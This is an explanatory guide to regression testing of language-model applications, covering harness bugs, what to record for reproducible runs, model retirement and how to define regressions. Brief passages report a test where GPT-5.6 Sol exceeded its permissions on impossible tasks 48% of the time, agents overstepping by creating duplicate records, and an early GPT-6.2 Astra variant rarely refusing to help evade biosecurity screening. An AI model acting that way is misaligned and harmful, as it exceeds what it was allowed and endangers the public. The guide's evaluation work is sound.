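| The harness fails to check for invalid data or settings | 17.2% |
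| The harness calculates something wrongly | 8.3% |
| A change or fault in outside software breaks the harness | 7.6% |
| A setting is missing, has a poor default or does not take effect | 7.0% |
| The harness does not work on the user's type of system | 5.2% |

Design constraints, mismatched components and poor handling of memory or other resources account for another 9.1%.

The causes of issues vary across the five stages of an evaluation. During installation, 36.2% of issues come from outside software or an incompatible system. When users specify the model, data and grader, missing features and poor documentation cause 59.9%. Problems with memory and other resources mostly appear while the model is running. At the scoring stage, wrong calculations cause 25.9% of issues and missing checks cause 22.5%. Few issues concern reporting, the final stage, but harnesses also offer the fewest features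 there.

Some scoring errors come from assumptions about the data. The lm-eval code for BBQ, a test of social bias, relied on certain answers always appearing in fixed positions. When someone ran it on data arranged differently, it misclassified more than 8,000 answers. Other scoring errors are mistakes in a formula. A function in the Evaluate library for measuring how well two image regions overlap ignored false positives, so it calculated a different measure. A user found the error by comparing the results with another program's.

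A bug like this may affect the baseline and the new run equally, in which case the comparison can still be useful. It does more harm if it hides the answers that changed, or if someone fixes it between the two runs.

These percentages describe what users complain about, not what does the most damage. A spelling mistake in the documentation counts as much as a bug that corrupts every score. Popular projects attract more reports, and people who never manage to install a harness can't report problems with its scoring.

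A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also did most of the sorting, and the researchers labelled the other 377 issues by hand. On kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, the model scored 0.93 against the final human labels for the stage and 0.87 for the cause. But the researchers adjusted the model's instructions until its labels matched theirs well, and they appear to have measured the final agreement on the same sample, so the model may have done worse on the other issues. The two human labellers also found causes hard to judge, with an agreement of only 0.76 before they discussed their differences. The broad ranking of causes is probably sound, but small differences between causes are unreliable.

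The figures for what harnesses can do are more reliable, because the researchers checked all 57 themselves:

| Capability | Harnesses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate an overall score | 55 | 96.5% |
| Break scores down by slice | 23 | 40.4% |
| Estimate the uncertainty of a score | 13 | 22.8% |
| Raise an alert when scores fall between runs | 5 | 8.8% |
| Sample live traffic | 4 | 7.0% |

The survey's figures cover image, speech and robotics software as well as language models. Its example of a harness with regression alerts is TorchBench, which tests the speed of the machine-learning library PyTorch. So at most four of the surveyed harnesses can alert a team when a language model's answers get worse.

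### What a team still has to build

Nearly all of these harnesses can handle the first half of a regression test, which is running the test cases and calculating a score. With most of them, the team has to write the second half itself. After each run, a script needs to:

1. Find the right baseline, which is usually the last run of the version now in use.
2. Check that both runs used the same test cases, task version, grader and limits, and that no results are missing.
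3. Match the test cases by their IDs and list the flips.
4. Compare the scores for each important slice as well as the overall score.
5. Decide whether the change is large enough to matter, and block the release or alert someone if it is.

The first four steps are ordinary programming, and a harness that stores every output makes them much easier. lm-eval includes a script that compares results from two backends, which a team could adapt. The fifth step needs a threshold. A suitable one depends on how much the scores vary by chance and how serious each kind of mistake would be, so no harness can supply it without that information.

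The team also has to supply the test cases. Public benchmarks cover general abilities, but a regression suite needs questions from the application's users, including ones the application has answered badly before. Since few harnesses can sample live traffic, most teams will need a separate way to collect real conversations, remove personal information and turn the useful ones into test cases.

The team should also test the harness itself. A simple method is to keep a small file of correct and incorrect outputs with known grades, and run the grader on it after every upgrade. If any grades change, the team should find out why before it trusts a new score.

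## What must be recorded to run the same test again

Before a team compares a new run with its baseline, it has to know that both runs used the same test. The questions must match, and so must everything else that can change the score, apart from the one thing the team is studying.

| What can change the score | What to record |
|---|---|
| Dataset revision | The file's version and fingerprint, and the IDs of the test cases used |
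| Prompt template | The full text, including spaces and line breaks |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Which examples, in what order, and what separates them |
| Decoding settings, which control how the model chooses its words | Temperature, token limit, reasoning effort, and any setting left at its default |
| Answer extraction | The rule that picks the answer out of the output |
| Averaging rule | Whether each test case or each topic counts equally |
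| Grader | The code version, or the grader model's snapshot and instructions |
| Harness version | The release number and the task version |
| Inference software | The provider, or the name and version of the program that runs the model |
| Model snapshot | The dated name |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. For an agent, the record must also include the tools and the limits on time and tokens.

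For the geography tutor, a short record might look like this:

```
run: capitals-2026-12-02, 5 runs per test case
dataset: capitals.jsonl, 300 cases, sha256 7c1e...
prompt: tutor_v12.txt, sha256 51ab...
worked_examples: case-004, case-017 (separated by a line break)
model_requested: gpt-5-mini
model_returned: gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07
provider: OpenAI API
temperature: not set (provider's default)
max_output_tokens: 2000
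extraction: last line, punctuation removed
grader: includes, version 3
average: each test case counts equally
harness: inspect_ai 0.3.206, task version 2-A
outputs: capitals-2026-12-02.eval
```

The record has two lines for the model because the provider may be able to point the requested name at a newer snapshot. The provider's reply often includes the dated name. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that lists the model as gpt-4o-mini, while data stored with the outputs identify it as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18. The temperature line is useful even though the team kept the default, because the provider may later change it.

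### How much small details matter

Some of these items look too minor to record. Biderman and colleagues also tried the two prompt styles from their ARC-Easy test, full answers and letters, with several models on ARC Challenge, a set of harder questions.

| Model | Full answers | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
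| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

The change of style lowered Falcon-7B's score by 14 points and raised Mistral-7B's by 22, which widened Mistral's lead from 10 points to 46. The margins of error were below 3 points, so chance does not explain these shifts. Biderman and colleagues suspect that the developers of the Mistral and Llama models used the letter style for their published ARC scores without documenting it, which would explain why others struggled to reproduce those scores.

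A similar puzzle arose in 2023, when users noticed that LLaMA-65B scored much lower on a public ranking than in its developers' paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the code. The company, which hosts open models and ran the ranking, compared three programs that all ran MMLU:

| Model | Original MMLU code | HELM | lm-eval (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
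| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

Falcon-40B came third of these four models with the original code and HELM, and first with lm-eval. The prompts differed only slightly. For instance, lm-eval left out a line naming the topic and added the word "Choices". The programs also extracted answers differently. The original code compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D. HELM took the model's most likely next token, so a model got no credit if that token was an unrelated word, even if it ranked the right letter above the other three. lm-eval compared the probabilities of whole answers, each with its letter in front.

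Contributors then changed lm-eval to match the original code, so an MMLU score from lm-eval in early 2023 is not comparable with a later one, even for the same model. Stanford responded by publishing more detail. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gave all the models the same five worked examples per subject, used the same prompts for all except Claude, and released every prompt and prediction.

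All the models in these two comparisons are old, and newer ones follow instructions better. However, a 2025 study found large effects in somewhat newer models from an even smaller change. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character between the worked examples in the prompt. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, and ran MMLU with each:

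| Model | Best score | Worst score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 45.6 |

The researchers could put any of the three small models first by choosing the character that separates the examples. These results are the extremes of 30 attempts, though, and few people would separate examples with a question mark. GPT-4o averaged 69.3%, so most characters lowered its score far less than the worst one did. The effect also depended on the benchmark. On ARC Challenge, the four open models' scores varied by only 2 to 10 points.

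The problem seems to arise partly because the models could not tell where one example ended and the next began. When the researchers added a line to the prompt naming the separator, Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU rose from 49.7% to 63.9%. Newer models may be less sensitive, which a team can check by making a harmless change to the prompt's layout, rerunning the suite and seeing how far the score moves.

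Answer extraction can have an even larger effect. EleutherAI's *Releases* lists a 2024 change to how lm-eval extracted answers in MGSM, a set of maths word problems in several languages. The change raised the English score from 0 to 50%. The old code had evidently been missing correct answers, which made the model look unable to do maths.

The averaging rule matters whenever topics have different numbers of questions. Suppose a model answers 190 of 200 questions about capitals correctly, but only 10 of 20 about rivers. Its score is 90.9% if each question counts equally and 72.5% if each topic does. Biderman and colleagues report that this choice changes MMLU scores by several points, and that publications often don't specify the rule.

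Even a measure's name can be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues calculated it for Llama-2-7B from the same predictions on the same text and got 5.47 per token but 8.79 per word. A team that switched programs between runs could easily mistake this difference for a severe regression.

### Version numbers for tests

Few people will check a dozen settings by hand before every comparison, but a version number can replace some of that checking if it changes whenever scores stop being comparable. Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 ready-made tests for Inspect, labels each test's version with a number and a letter, such as 3-A. According to Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, contributors must raise the number after any change that could affect results, including bug fixes and changes to the dataset, prompt or scoring,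 so results from 3-A and 4-A may not be comparable. They change the letter when the commands for running the test change, which leaves results from 3-A and 3-B comparable.

Inspect records the task version and the versions of its software packages in each log, so a script can check that they match before comparing runs.

Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* gives an example from MLE-bench, which tests whether an agent can build machine-learning models for past competitions. Version 4-B, released a week after 3-A in February 2026, raised the time limit for each test case to six minutes. GPT-4o beat the median human entry in 10 of 22 competitions (45.5%) under 3-A and 13 of 22 (59.1%) under 4-B. The guide attributes the rise to the extra time, which is plausible, but a difference of three competitions could easily be chance.

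When the test's version has changed between two runs, Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* suggests either rerunning the old model on the new version or installing the old version and running the new model on it. Rerunning the old model is usually better for a regression suite because the new version may have fixed a fault, but it requires the old model to be available.

### Rescoring, rerunning and replacing the model

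People use "repeating a test" for three different things, and each answers a different question.

**Rescoring stored outputs** means running a grader again over saved answers, which doesn't require the original model. Inspect does this with the `inspect score` command. Rescoring can show whether the old score was right and how much a different grader changes it. In the MGSM case, anyone who had saved the outputs could have corrected the score without making new requests. The rejected SQL queries in OpenAI's example could be regraded in the same way.

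Rescoring with a code grader should give the same result every time. A model grader's scores may vary, and the model snapshot it uses can be retired. If a person corrects a score by hand, the record should keep the original score and the reason for the change. UK AISI's Inspect has functions for this that keep a history of edits.

The team can check whether the recorded settings are enough to reproduce the result by sending the same prompts to the same model snapshot again. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, something changed that the record doesn't cover. The scores are unlikely to match exactly even when nothing has changed, partly because of small numerical differences in how computers run the model.

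Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared each answer's score with the official one. On a benchmark of factual questions, about 92% of scores agreed, which is consistent with random sampling. Two other benchmarks revealed real problems. In one, the new run followed the same HELM recipe as the official run but selected different test cases, because other software had changed the order of the rows in the dataset. A record should therefore list the IDs of the test cases as well as the rule for choosing them.

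In the other case, the official run had failed to collect any text from the Pythia models, so their empty answers scored zero. The local run produced real answers with low scores. Someone who saw only the averages might have mistaken the difference for a small improvement in a weak model.

Running the same test on a successor model can show whether the application will still work after the switch, which is usually what the business needs to know. It cannot confirm the old model's result. A lower score also doesn't prove that the new model is less capable, since the team may have spent months adapting the prompt to the old one.

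Sometimes the settings must change too. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI recommended replacing gpt-5-pro with gpt-5.6-sol in "pro" reasoning mode. The pro version had been a separate model and became a setting, so a record that listed only the model's name would omit it.

### When the old model is no longer available

A team that uses a commercial model can rerun a snapshot only until the provider shuts it down. OpenAI's recent and planned shutdowns include:

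| Date | Models |
|---|---|
| October 23, 2026 | gpt-3.5-turbo, several GPT-4 snapshots, the first GPT-4o snapshot, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini |
| December 11, 2026 | The first snapshots of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 pro, along with o3 and o3-pro |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini |
| April 1, 2027 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 nano |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's schedule. The others come from Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) and *The Next OpenAI API Shutoff* (2026). The October shutdown went ahead, as Batista reported four days later in *Fim de uma era* (2026). Other companies also retire models, and Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) includes a deadline for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

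GPT-5 will have been available for 16 months by its shutdown date. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring its main models and at least three for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after the shutdown date, so a company that badly needs to keep an old model can ask.

A dated snapshot fails visibly when it disappears, but an undated name may not. In *Clarification needed*, a developer on OpenAI's forum asked whether "gpt-5-mini" would still work after the only snapshot on the shutdown list had gone, and which model it would then reach. The question was reasonable because OpenAI's October list included undated names next to the snapshots, while its December list had only dated ones. If the name moves to another model, a regression suite that uses it will keep running and compare two different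 models without warning.

The recommended successor can also change. The developer's question mentions gpt-5.4-mini as the replacement for GPT-5 mini. By August, OpenAI recommended gpt-5.6-terra, and in late November *openai api models*, endoflife.date's list of retirement dates, gave gpt-6.1-terra. A team that tested gpt-5.4-mini in June would have to test again if it wanted the latest recommended model.

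Open models avoid this problem because a team can keep its own copy of the model's files. The team should record the exact revision. In lm-eval, a specific revision ID is safer than "revision=main", which loads whatever the main version is that day. The team also needs to keep the software that runs the model. Some teams may want to run a small open model alongside their commercial one in every test. If both models' scores change, the cause is probably in the test or the harness.

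### What to save before the cutoff

Stored outputs record the old model's answers to the questions the team asked. Years after that model is shut down, the team can still regrade those answers with a better grader, compare them with the successor's, and list the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

Stored outputs only show how the old model responded to the prompts it was tested on. Suppose that, a month after the switch, users complain that the tutor confuses the country of Georgia with the US state. If no old test case covers Georgia, the team can't tell whether this is a regression or the old model made the same mistake. Stored outputs also can't show how the old model would have responded to a revised prompt. If the team saved only one answer per question, it can't tell how much the old model's answers varied.

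The best time to deal with this is while both models are available:

1. Freeze the test cases, prompt, grader and harness version.
2. Run the old snapshot several times and save every output.
3. Run the successor the same number of times with the same prompt. Change only the model and any settings that it doesn't accept, and record those.
4. Grade both sets with the same grader, and read the cases where the models differ.
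5. Adapt the prompt to the successor if necessary, and save the result as a separate run.
6. Send the old model a larger collection of real questions, with personal information removed, and store the answers ungraded.

With 300 test cases and five runs of each model, steps 2 and 3 produce 3,000 answers. Step 3 shows the effect of changing only the model, and step 5 shows how the application will perform in practice. Without step 3, the team can't separate the new model's effect from that of the new prompt. Step 6 takes little effort and helps the team investigate complaints like the one about Georgia, because it can search the stored answers later and grade only those it needs.

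The successor's final run then becomes the new baseline. The team should also keep the old model's results, because small declines that are each acceptable can add up over successive replacements.

### Shared formats for records

Each harness has its own log format, so a team that changes harness may be unable to read its old records with the new software. Every Eval Ever is an attempt to solve this. Batzner and colleagues designed a common format and wrote converters for logs from HELM, lm-eval and Inspect. Each record covers one run and has five parts:

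- who produced the result and where it came from
- the model and how the evaluator accessed it
- the settings
- the scores, including whether higher or lower is better
- optionally, a separate file with the prompt, output and score for each test case

The main record can include a fingerprint of the separate file that holds the outputs, which would show whether anyone had altered them. People who submit results to the project's public collection cannot overwrite them and must issue a correction if they need to change something.

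The format standardises how people describe a test but doesn't guarantee a complete description. A record must give the harness, the model and the scores, but the decoding settings and even the date of the run are optional. Batzner and colleagues made these optional because a stricter format would have excluded most existing results.

The collection shows how much evaluators leave out. By May 2026, it covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results in 31 source formats. When each format counts equally, only 23% of results included the temperature and 27% included the platform that ran the model. When each result counts equally, only about 2% included the platform, because about 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website about research papers, and papers rarely give such details. Logs taken directly from a harness are usually more complete.

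Other projects have begun to build on this work. Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, plans to use the format for its own evals and to record the versions of the dataset, rubric and model grader. *Evaluation Cards* describes software that combines evaluation results with information about the model and benchmark. The software also indicates whether the results are reproducible and comparable.

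Inspect's own log format covers only tests run in Inspect, but it captures much more by default. Each log contains the task, dataset, model, package versions, settings, solver steps and every test case with its output and score. The UK AISI's *inspect log* commands can print a log as plain JSON for other programs to read, or export the configuration of an earlier run. By default, Inspect saves the raw requests and replies only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. For an important baseline, it is worth saving them all with the `--log-model-api` option, although this makes the log files larger.

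A team can check a record in any format by asking a colleague to repeat the run on another computer, using only the record and the files it lists. Any question the colleague has to ask points to a missing field, which the team can still fill in while the model is available.

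## What counts as a regression

Once a team has two comparable runs, it has to decide whether the new one is worse. Most changes to an application fix some test cases and break others, so the answer depends on how the team defines a regression.

### Three definitions

Suppose the team behind the geography tutor adds "Always use the current names of places and capitals" to the prompt and runs 300 test cases before and after the change.

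| Slice | Cases | Correct before | Correct after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current capitals | 200 | 180 (90%) | 192 (96%) | 16 | 4 |
| Rivers | 60 | 50 (83%) | 52 (87%) | 5 | 3 |
| Former capitals | 40 | 36 (90%) | 26 (65%) | 1 | 11 |
| All | 300 | 266 (88.7%) | 270 (90.0%) | 22 | 18 |

The new prompt caused 18 regressions if a regression is any test case that gets worse. It caused none if a regression is a fall in the average score, which rose by 1.3 points. It caused one if a regression is a fall beyond a threshold, say 5 points, in a chosen slice: the score on former capitals fell by 25 points. A student who asks what Brazil's capital was in 1950 now gets Brasília instead of Rio de Janeiro.

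The single-case definition raises too many alarms. If each of the 300 cases had only a 1% chance of changing from right to wrong by luck, the team would see at least one such change in 95% of comparisons (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Under this definition, a slip about a minor river also counts as much as a dangerous answer. And it can miss a decline, since an answer that becomes vague and confusing passes as long as it contains the word "Paris".

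The average hides trade-offs. With pass-or-fail scores, the average changes by the number of fixed cases minus the number of broken ones, divided by the total number of cases. Here, that is (22 − 18) ÷ 300. If a change fixes as many cases as it breaks, the average stays the same, however many it breaks.

Slices reveal a trade-off only if the gains and losses fall in different slices. If the team had put all its capitals in one slice, that slice would have gone from 216 correct out of 240 to 218, and the problem would have stayed hidden. A threshold also lets small losses accumulate. Four changes that each lower a slice's score by 4 points lower it by 16 in total without crossing a 5-point threshold, unless the team also compares each run with an older, fixed baseline. One newly wrong answer in a slice of 40 lowers the score by only 2.5 points, which is under the threshold however harmful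 the answer is.

A sensible rule therefore combines the definitions. The team can allow no failures on a short list of critical cases, set thresholds for the other slices, and use the average as a rough summary.

Some teams set a minimum score for release instead of comparing with a baseline. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* gives the example of a system that answers questions from documents and must achieve a context recall (the share of relevant material it finds) of at least 0.85. Recall could fall from 0.95 to 0.86 and the system would still pass, so a team that wants to catch regressions also needs a limit on the drop.

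### The GPT-3.5 study

Much of the case for slices comes from a 2023 experiment by Ma and colleagues. They asked five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family to label texts as toxic or non-toxic. The texts came from two datasets, one with 1,000 comments from the Civil Comments platform, 41 of them toxic, and the other with 174 GitHub discussions, 74 of them toxic.

They tried four prompts: a short instruction before the text, the same instruction after the text, a detailed instruction that explained what counts as toxic, and the short instruction with two labelled examples. They set the temperature to zero. The accuracy on Civil Comments was:

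| Model (release) | Short | Short, placed last | Detailed | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (March 2022) | 80.3% | 58.7% | 86.1% | 82.2% |
| text-davinci-003 (November 2022) | 86.2% | 81.4% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 (March 2023) | 76.7% | 74.3% | 91.5% | 73.3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 (June 2023) | 67.1% | 74.5% | 92.8% | 77.4% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (September 2023) | 68.8% | 51.8% | 73.3% | 82.0% |

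The researchers treated every pair of an older and a newer model as a possible update, which gave ten updates. Testing each update with four prompts on two datasets gave 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 47 of them (58.8%), and in 33 of those it fell by more than 5 points.

Updates did risk lowering accuracy, but 58.8% overstates how often an ordinary update did so, because the ten updates overlap and a weak model is counted several times. Between consecutive releases alone, accuracy fell in 16 of 32 comparisons. Developers could have received only one of the updates without asking for it, the change from the March to the June snapshot of gpt-3.5-turbo, and it lowered accuracy in three of eight comparisons.

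The same update often helped one prompt and hurt another. On Civil Comments, the June snapshot lowered accuracy by 9.6 points with the short prompt and raised it by 4.1 with the prompt that included examples. The detailed prompt was the best for the first four models, but the prompt with examples beat it by 8.7 points on the fifth. Effects also varied by task. Moving from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy by an average of 11.8 points on Civil Comments and lowered it by about 17 on the GitHub discussions.

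Ma and colleagues argue that teams should keep old versions of their prompts as well as track versions of the model. A prompt that did worse than another on one version of the model may do better on the next. A team that has kept its old prompts can rerun them all when the model changes instead of having to write new alternatives.

Individual answers changed more than the averages suggest. Overall, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong in an update, which would be about 33 cases in a suite of 300. Accuracy rose in 33 of the 80 comparisons, but in 29 of those (87.9%) the update broke at least one answer that had been right. A team that rejected any update with a broken case would have rejected most of the updates that improved accuracy.

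The 87.9% figure makes the problem seem worse than it is, because an update counts even if it breaks only one answer among 1,000. In one such update, accuracy with the detailed prompt rose by 7.7 points, while 1.8% of the previously correct answers became wrong. Most teams would accept that trade-off if the new errors were spread evenly and none was serious.

One might expect only borderline cases to flip. To check, the researchers sent each text to a model 20 times at a temperature of 0.7 and calculated the entropy of the answers:

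*E* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the 20 runs in which the model chose label *i*. If the model picks the same label every time, the entropy is 0. If it splits evenly between two labels, the entropy is at its maximum of 0.69 (with natural logarithms). Cases that went from right to wrong had higher entropy on average than unchanged cases (0.171 against 0.051 on Civil Comments). But 63.8% of the regressions had an entropy of 0, so a team that tried to save money by testing only the cases where the label varied between runs would miss most regressions.

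Regressions in the GitHub data were also concentrated in toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the dataset but contained 90% of the regressions. Among the toxic discussions, regressions were more common when the toxicity was severe, concerned politics or was aimed at someone's code. This is the main evidence that slicing a dataset can locate a problem, but the evidence for those three groups is weak. Their shares of regressions are all exact thirds (66.7%, 33.3% and 33.3%), so they may come from only a handful of discussions.

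The Civil Comments data are a stronger argument for slices, though the researchers don't point this out. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments are toxic, so a program that labelled everything non-toxic would score 95.9%, higher than any result in the table, without catching a single toxic comment. Scoring the toxic comments as a separate slice would make this failure obvious. The researchers also calculated F1, a measure designed for lopsided data, and found similar patterns.

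The percentages come from one task and one company's models, all now old, so they are weak evidence about a model released in 2026. The argument for slices holds whenever an update brings both gains and losses, whatever the exact percentages.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment on current models. The closest recent work is *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* by Toloka, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. Toloka ran GPT-5.5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, on 711 frozen office tasks. A model passed a task only if it left a database in exactly the right state.

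The GPT-5.6 models Sol and Terra had beaten GPT-5.5 on most public tests of agents, but on Toloka's tasks, every version of GPT-5.6 scored lower than GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. Sol scored 3.7 and 4.0 points lower at the two effort levels, and Terra scored 8.7 and 6.7 points lower. The newer models usually found the right information but then did too much, such as creating duplicate records.

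Toloka keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't check them, and it has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are not enough. Its strict grading also penalises an extra record that might be acceptable in a real office. Even so, the result is similar to the earlier one: a model that is better in general can be worse at a particular job.

### Where test cases come from

A regression suite needs test cases for the application's core workflows, its past failures and the things it must never do. OpenAI recommends a mix of typical, unusual and deliberately hostile inputs, labeled by experts. It also recommends logging everything during development, because the logs are a good source of cases.

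Core workflows are the tasks most users come for. For the tutor, these might be quizzing a student on capitals, explaining a wrong answer and adjusting the difficulty. The mix of questions should resemble real use, since results from a suite full of rare puzzles are weak evidence of how the tutor performs in an ordinary lesson.

Past failures are unrepresentative, so they belong in their own slice of the test suite. When a user reports that the tutor confused the country of Georgia with the US state, the team should add that question and a few variants, such as one about Georgia's rivers and one that mentions Atlanta. If the suite has only the original wording, someone could fix that one question without fixing the underlying confusion.

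*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in 2026, also describes a test based on an incident, this one involving Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model exceeds its permissions. Without the safeguards used in the live product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Now that the test has shown this improvement, its main use will be to detect regressions in later models.

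Forbidden behaviour needs the strictest rule, usually that any failure blocks the release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, describes a regression of this kind. In SecureBio's tests, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, earlier models had refused to help people evade biosecurity screening, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

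With the filters on, every variant refused throughout. A test of the finished product alone would have given a perfect score and missed that one of its two layers of protection had failed. Teams whose applications have several safeguards should test each one separately as well as all of them together.

### When to run the suite

A team should rerun its suite after a change to any part of the application that can affect the answers:

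| What changes | Cases that need particular attention |
|---|---|
| The model or its settings | The whole suite, with older prompts as well as the current one |
| The prompt | The whole suite, including topics that the new wording doesn't mention |
| The retrieval index (the documents that the application searches) | Questions that depend on new, changed or deleted documents, and questions that the documents can't answer |
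| The tools | Tasks that use each tool, including some where the tool fails |
| Nothing that the team knows of | A scheduled run, in case the provider has changed something |

Switching to a new model usually takes the most work. In *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025) describe the process at IBM Japan, where the team reuses the test cases from the original development, then revises the prompts until the new model passes. They expect this to take as much prompt work as building the application did, but give no measurements.

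Changes to settings are easy to overlook. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium because its tests had shown only slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. The tests had measured the decline correctly, but the company and its users disagreed about whether it was acceptable. A team can't settle that question by setting a threshold unless someone has asked users how much decline they would accept.

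Some faults appear only in circumstances that a test suite never creates. On March 26, Anthropic made a change that was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. A suite that starts each test case in a fresh session can't detect a bug like this. If an application remembers earlier conversation, some of its test cases should include a long conversation with a break in it.

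Running every test case after every edit soon becomes slow and expensive, so many teams will want a small set as well as the full one. The tutor's team might run 40 cases whenever someone edits the prompt, and all 300, several times each, before a release and once a week. The small set should contain the critical cases, a few from each slice and the most recent failures.

A small test set works well for catching complete failures but poorly for measuring slight declines. With 40 cases, each one is worth 2.5 points, so a real drop of 3 points looks like a single wrong answer. The harm from the April 2026 instruction to keep Claude Code's answers short was missed in a similar way until a broader set of evals showed it. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply.

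Anthropic now runs a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also removes lines from the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. For changes that might make the model less capable in exchange for another benefit, it has promised a longer trial period and a gradual release.

### Hard tests and tests that should always pass

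Teams should report regression tests separately from tests of progress, because regression scores should stay near 100% and progress scores start much lower. Suppose an AI tutor passes 198 of 200 regression cases and 30 of 100 difficult cases that measure progress. After an update, it passes 190 and 40. The combined score rises from 76.0% to 76.7%, although the tutor now fails eight more tests of behavior that users rely on.

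The two kinds of failure also call for different responses. If the tutor fails a question about plate tectonics that it has never answered correctly, someone can add it to a list of things to improve. If it fails a question it has passed for six months, someone should find out why before the release.

Once the tutor passes the tectonics question reliably, it becomes a regression case. The team should also add cases whenever users report a new kind of failure or the application gains a feature. It should retire a case when the feature it tests has been removed, when the right answer has changed and nobody can write a new reference answer, or when several other cases test the same thing. The team should record the reason for each removal and give the suite a new version number, since deleting a few failing cases is the easiest way to raise a score.

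A regression suite should not drop a case just because models always pass it, though that is a good reason to drop it from a test of progress. StrongReject tests whether a model resists attempts to trick it into breaking its rules. For its safety report on GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the StrongReject examples on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had been consistently safe. If a later model failed one of the removed examples, the shortened test would not show it.

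Whether a score counts as a regression depends on the baseline. In the same test, GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant but higher than the October version of GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI investigated the drop and attributed some of the errors to the grader. The rest appeared to be a real regression in some requests for help with illicit activity. OpenAI had to break the results down by category and read the failed answers to learn this.

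### Why Anthropic's evals missed three faults

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse. The company ran evals, had engineers try out changes by hand, and released changes to a small group first, but none of these checks caught the faults.

The first fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. When it affected 0.8% of requests, it could have lowered an average score by at most 0.8 points, even if every affected answer had been wrong. But after one request went to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went there too, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. A separate score for each type of server would have shown the fault much more clearly than an average across all requests.

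The second fault began on August 25 and occasionally made Claude choose very unlikely tokens. Some people who wrote in English received a Thai or Chinese word in the middle of the reply, and some received code with obvious errors. A grader that only looks for "Paris" would pass an answer that also contained a stray Thai word. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its pre-deployment checks.

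The third fault involved the step that picks out the most likely next tokens. In December 2024, engineers found that the most likely token sometimes went missing, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which sometimes made this step return completely wrong results. The bug depended on details such as how many requests the chips were processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A test that sent one request at a time might never have triggered it.

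The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different systems, so the complaints seemed inconsistent. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evals and had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. It has since developed evals that better distinguish working systems from broken ones.

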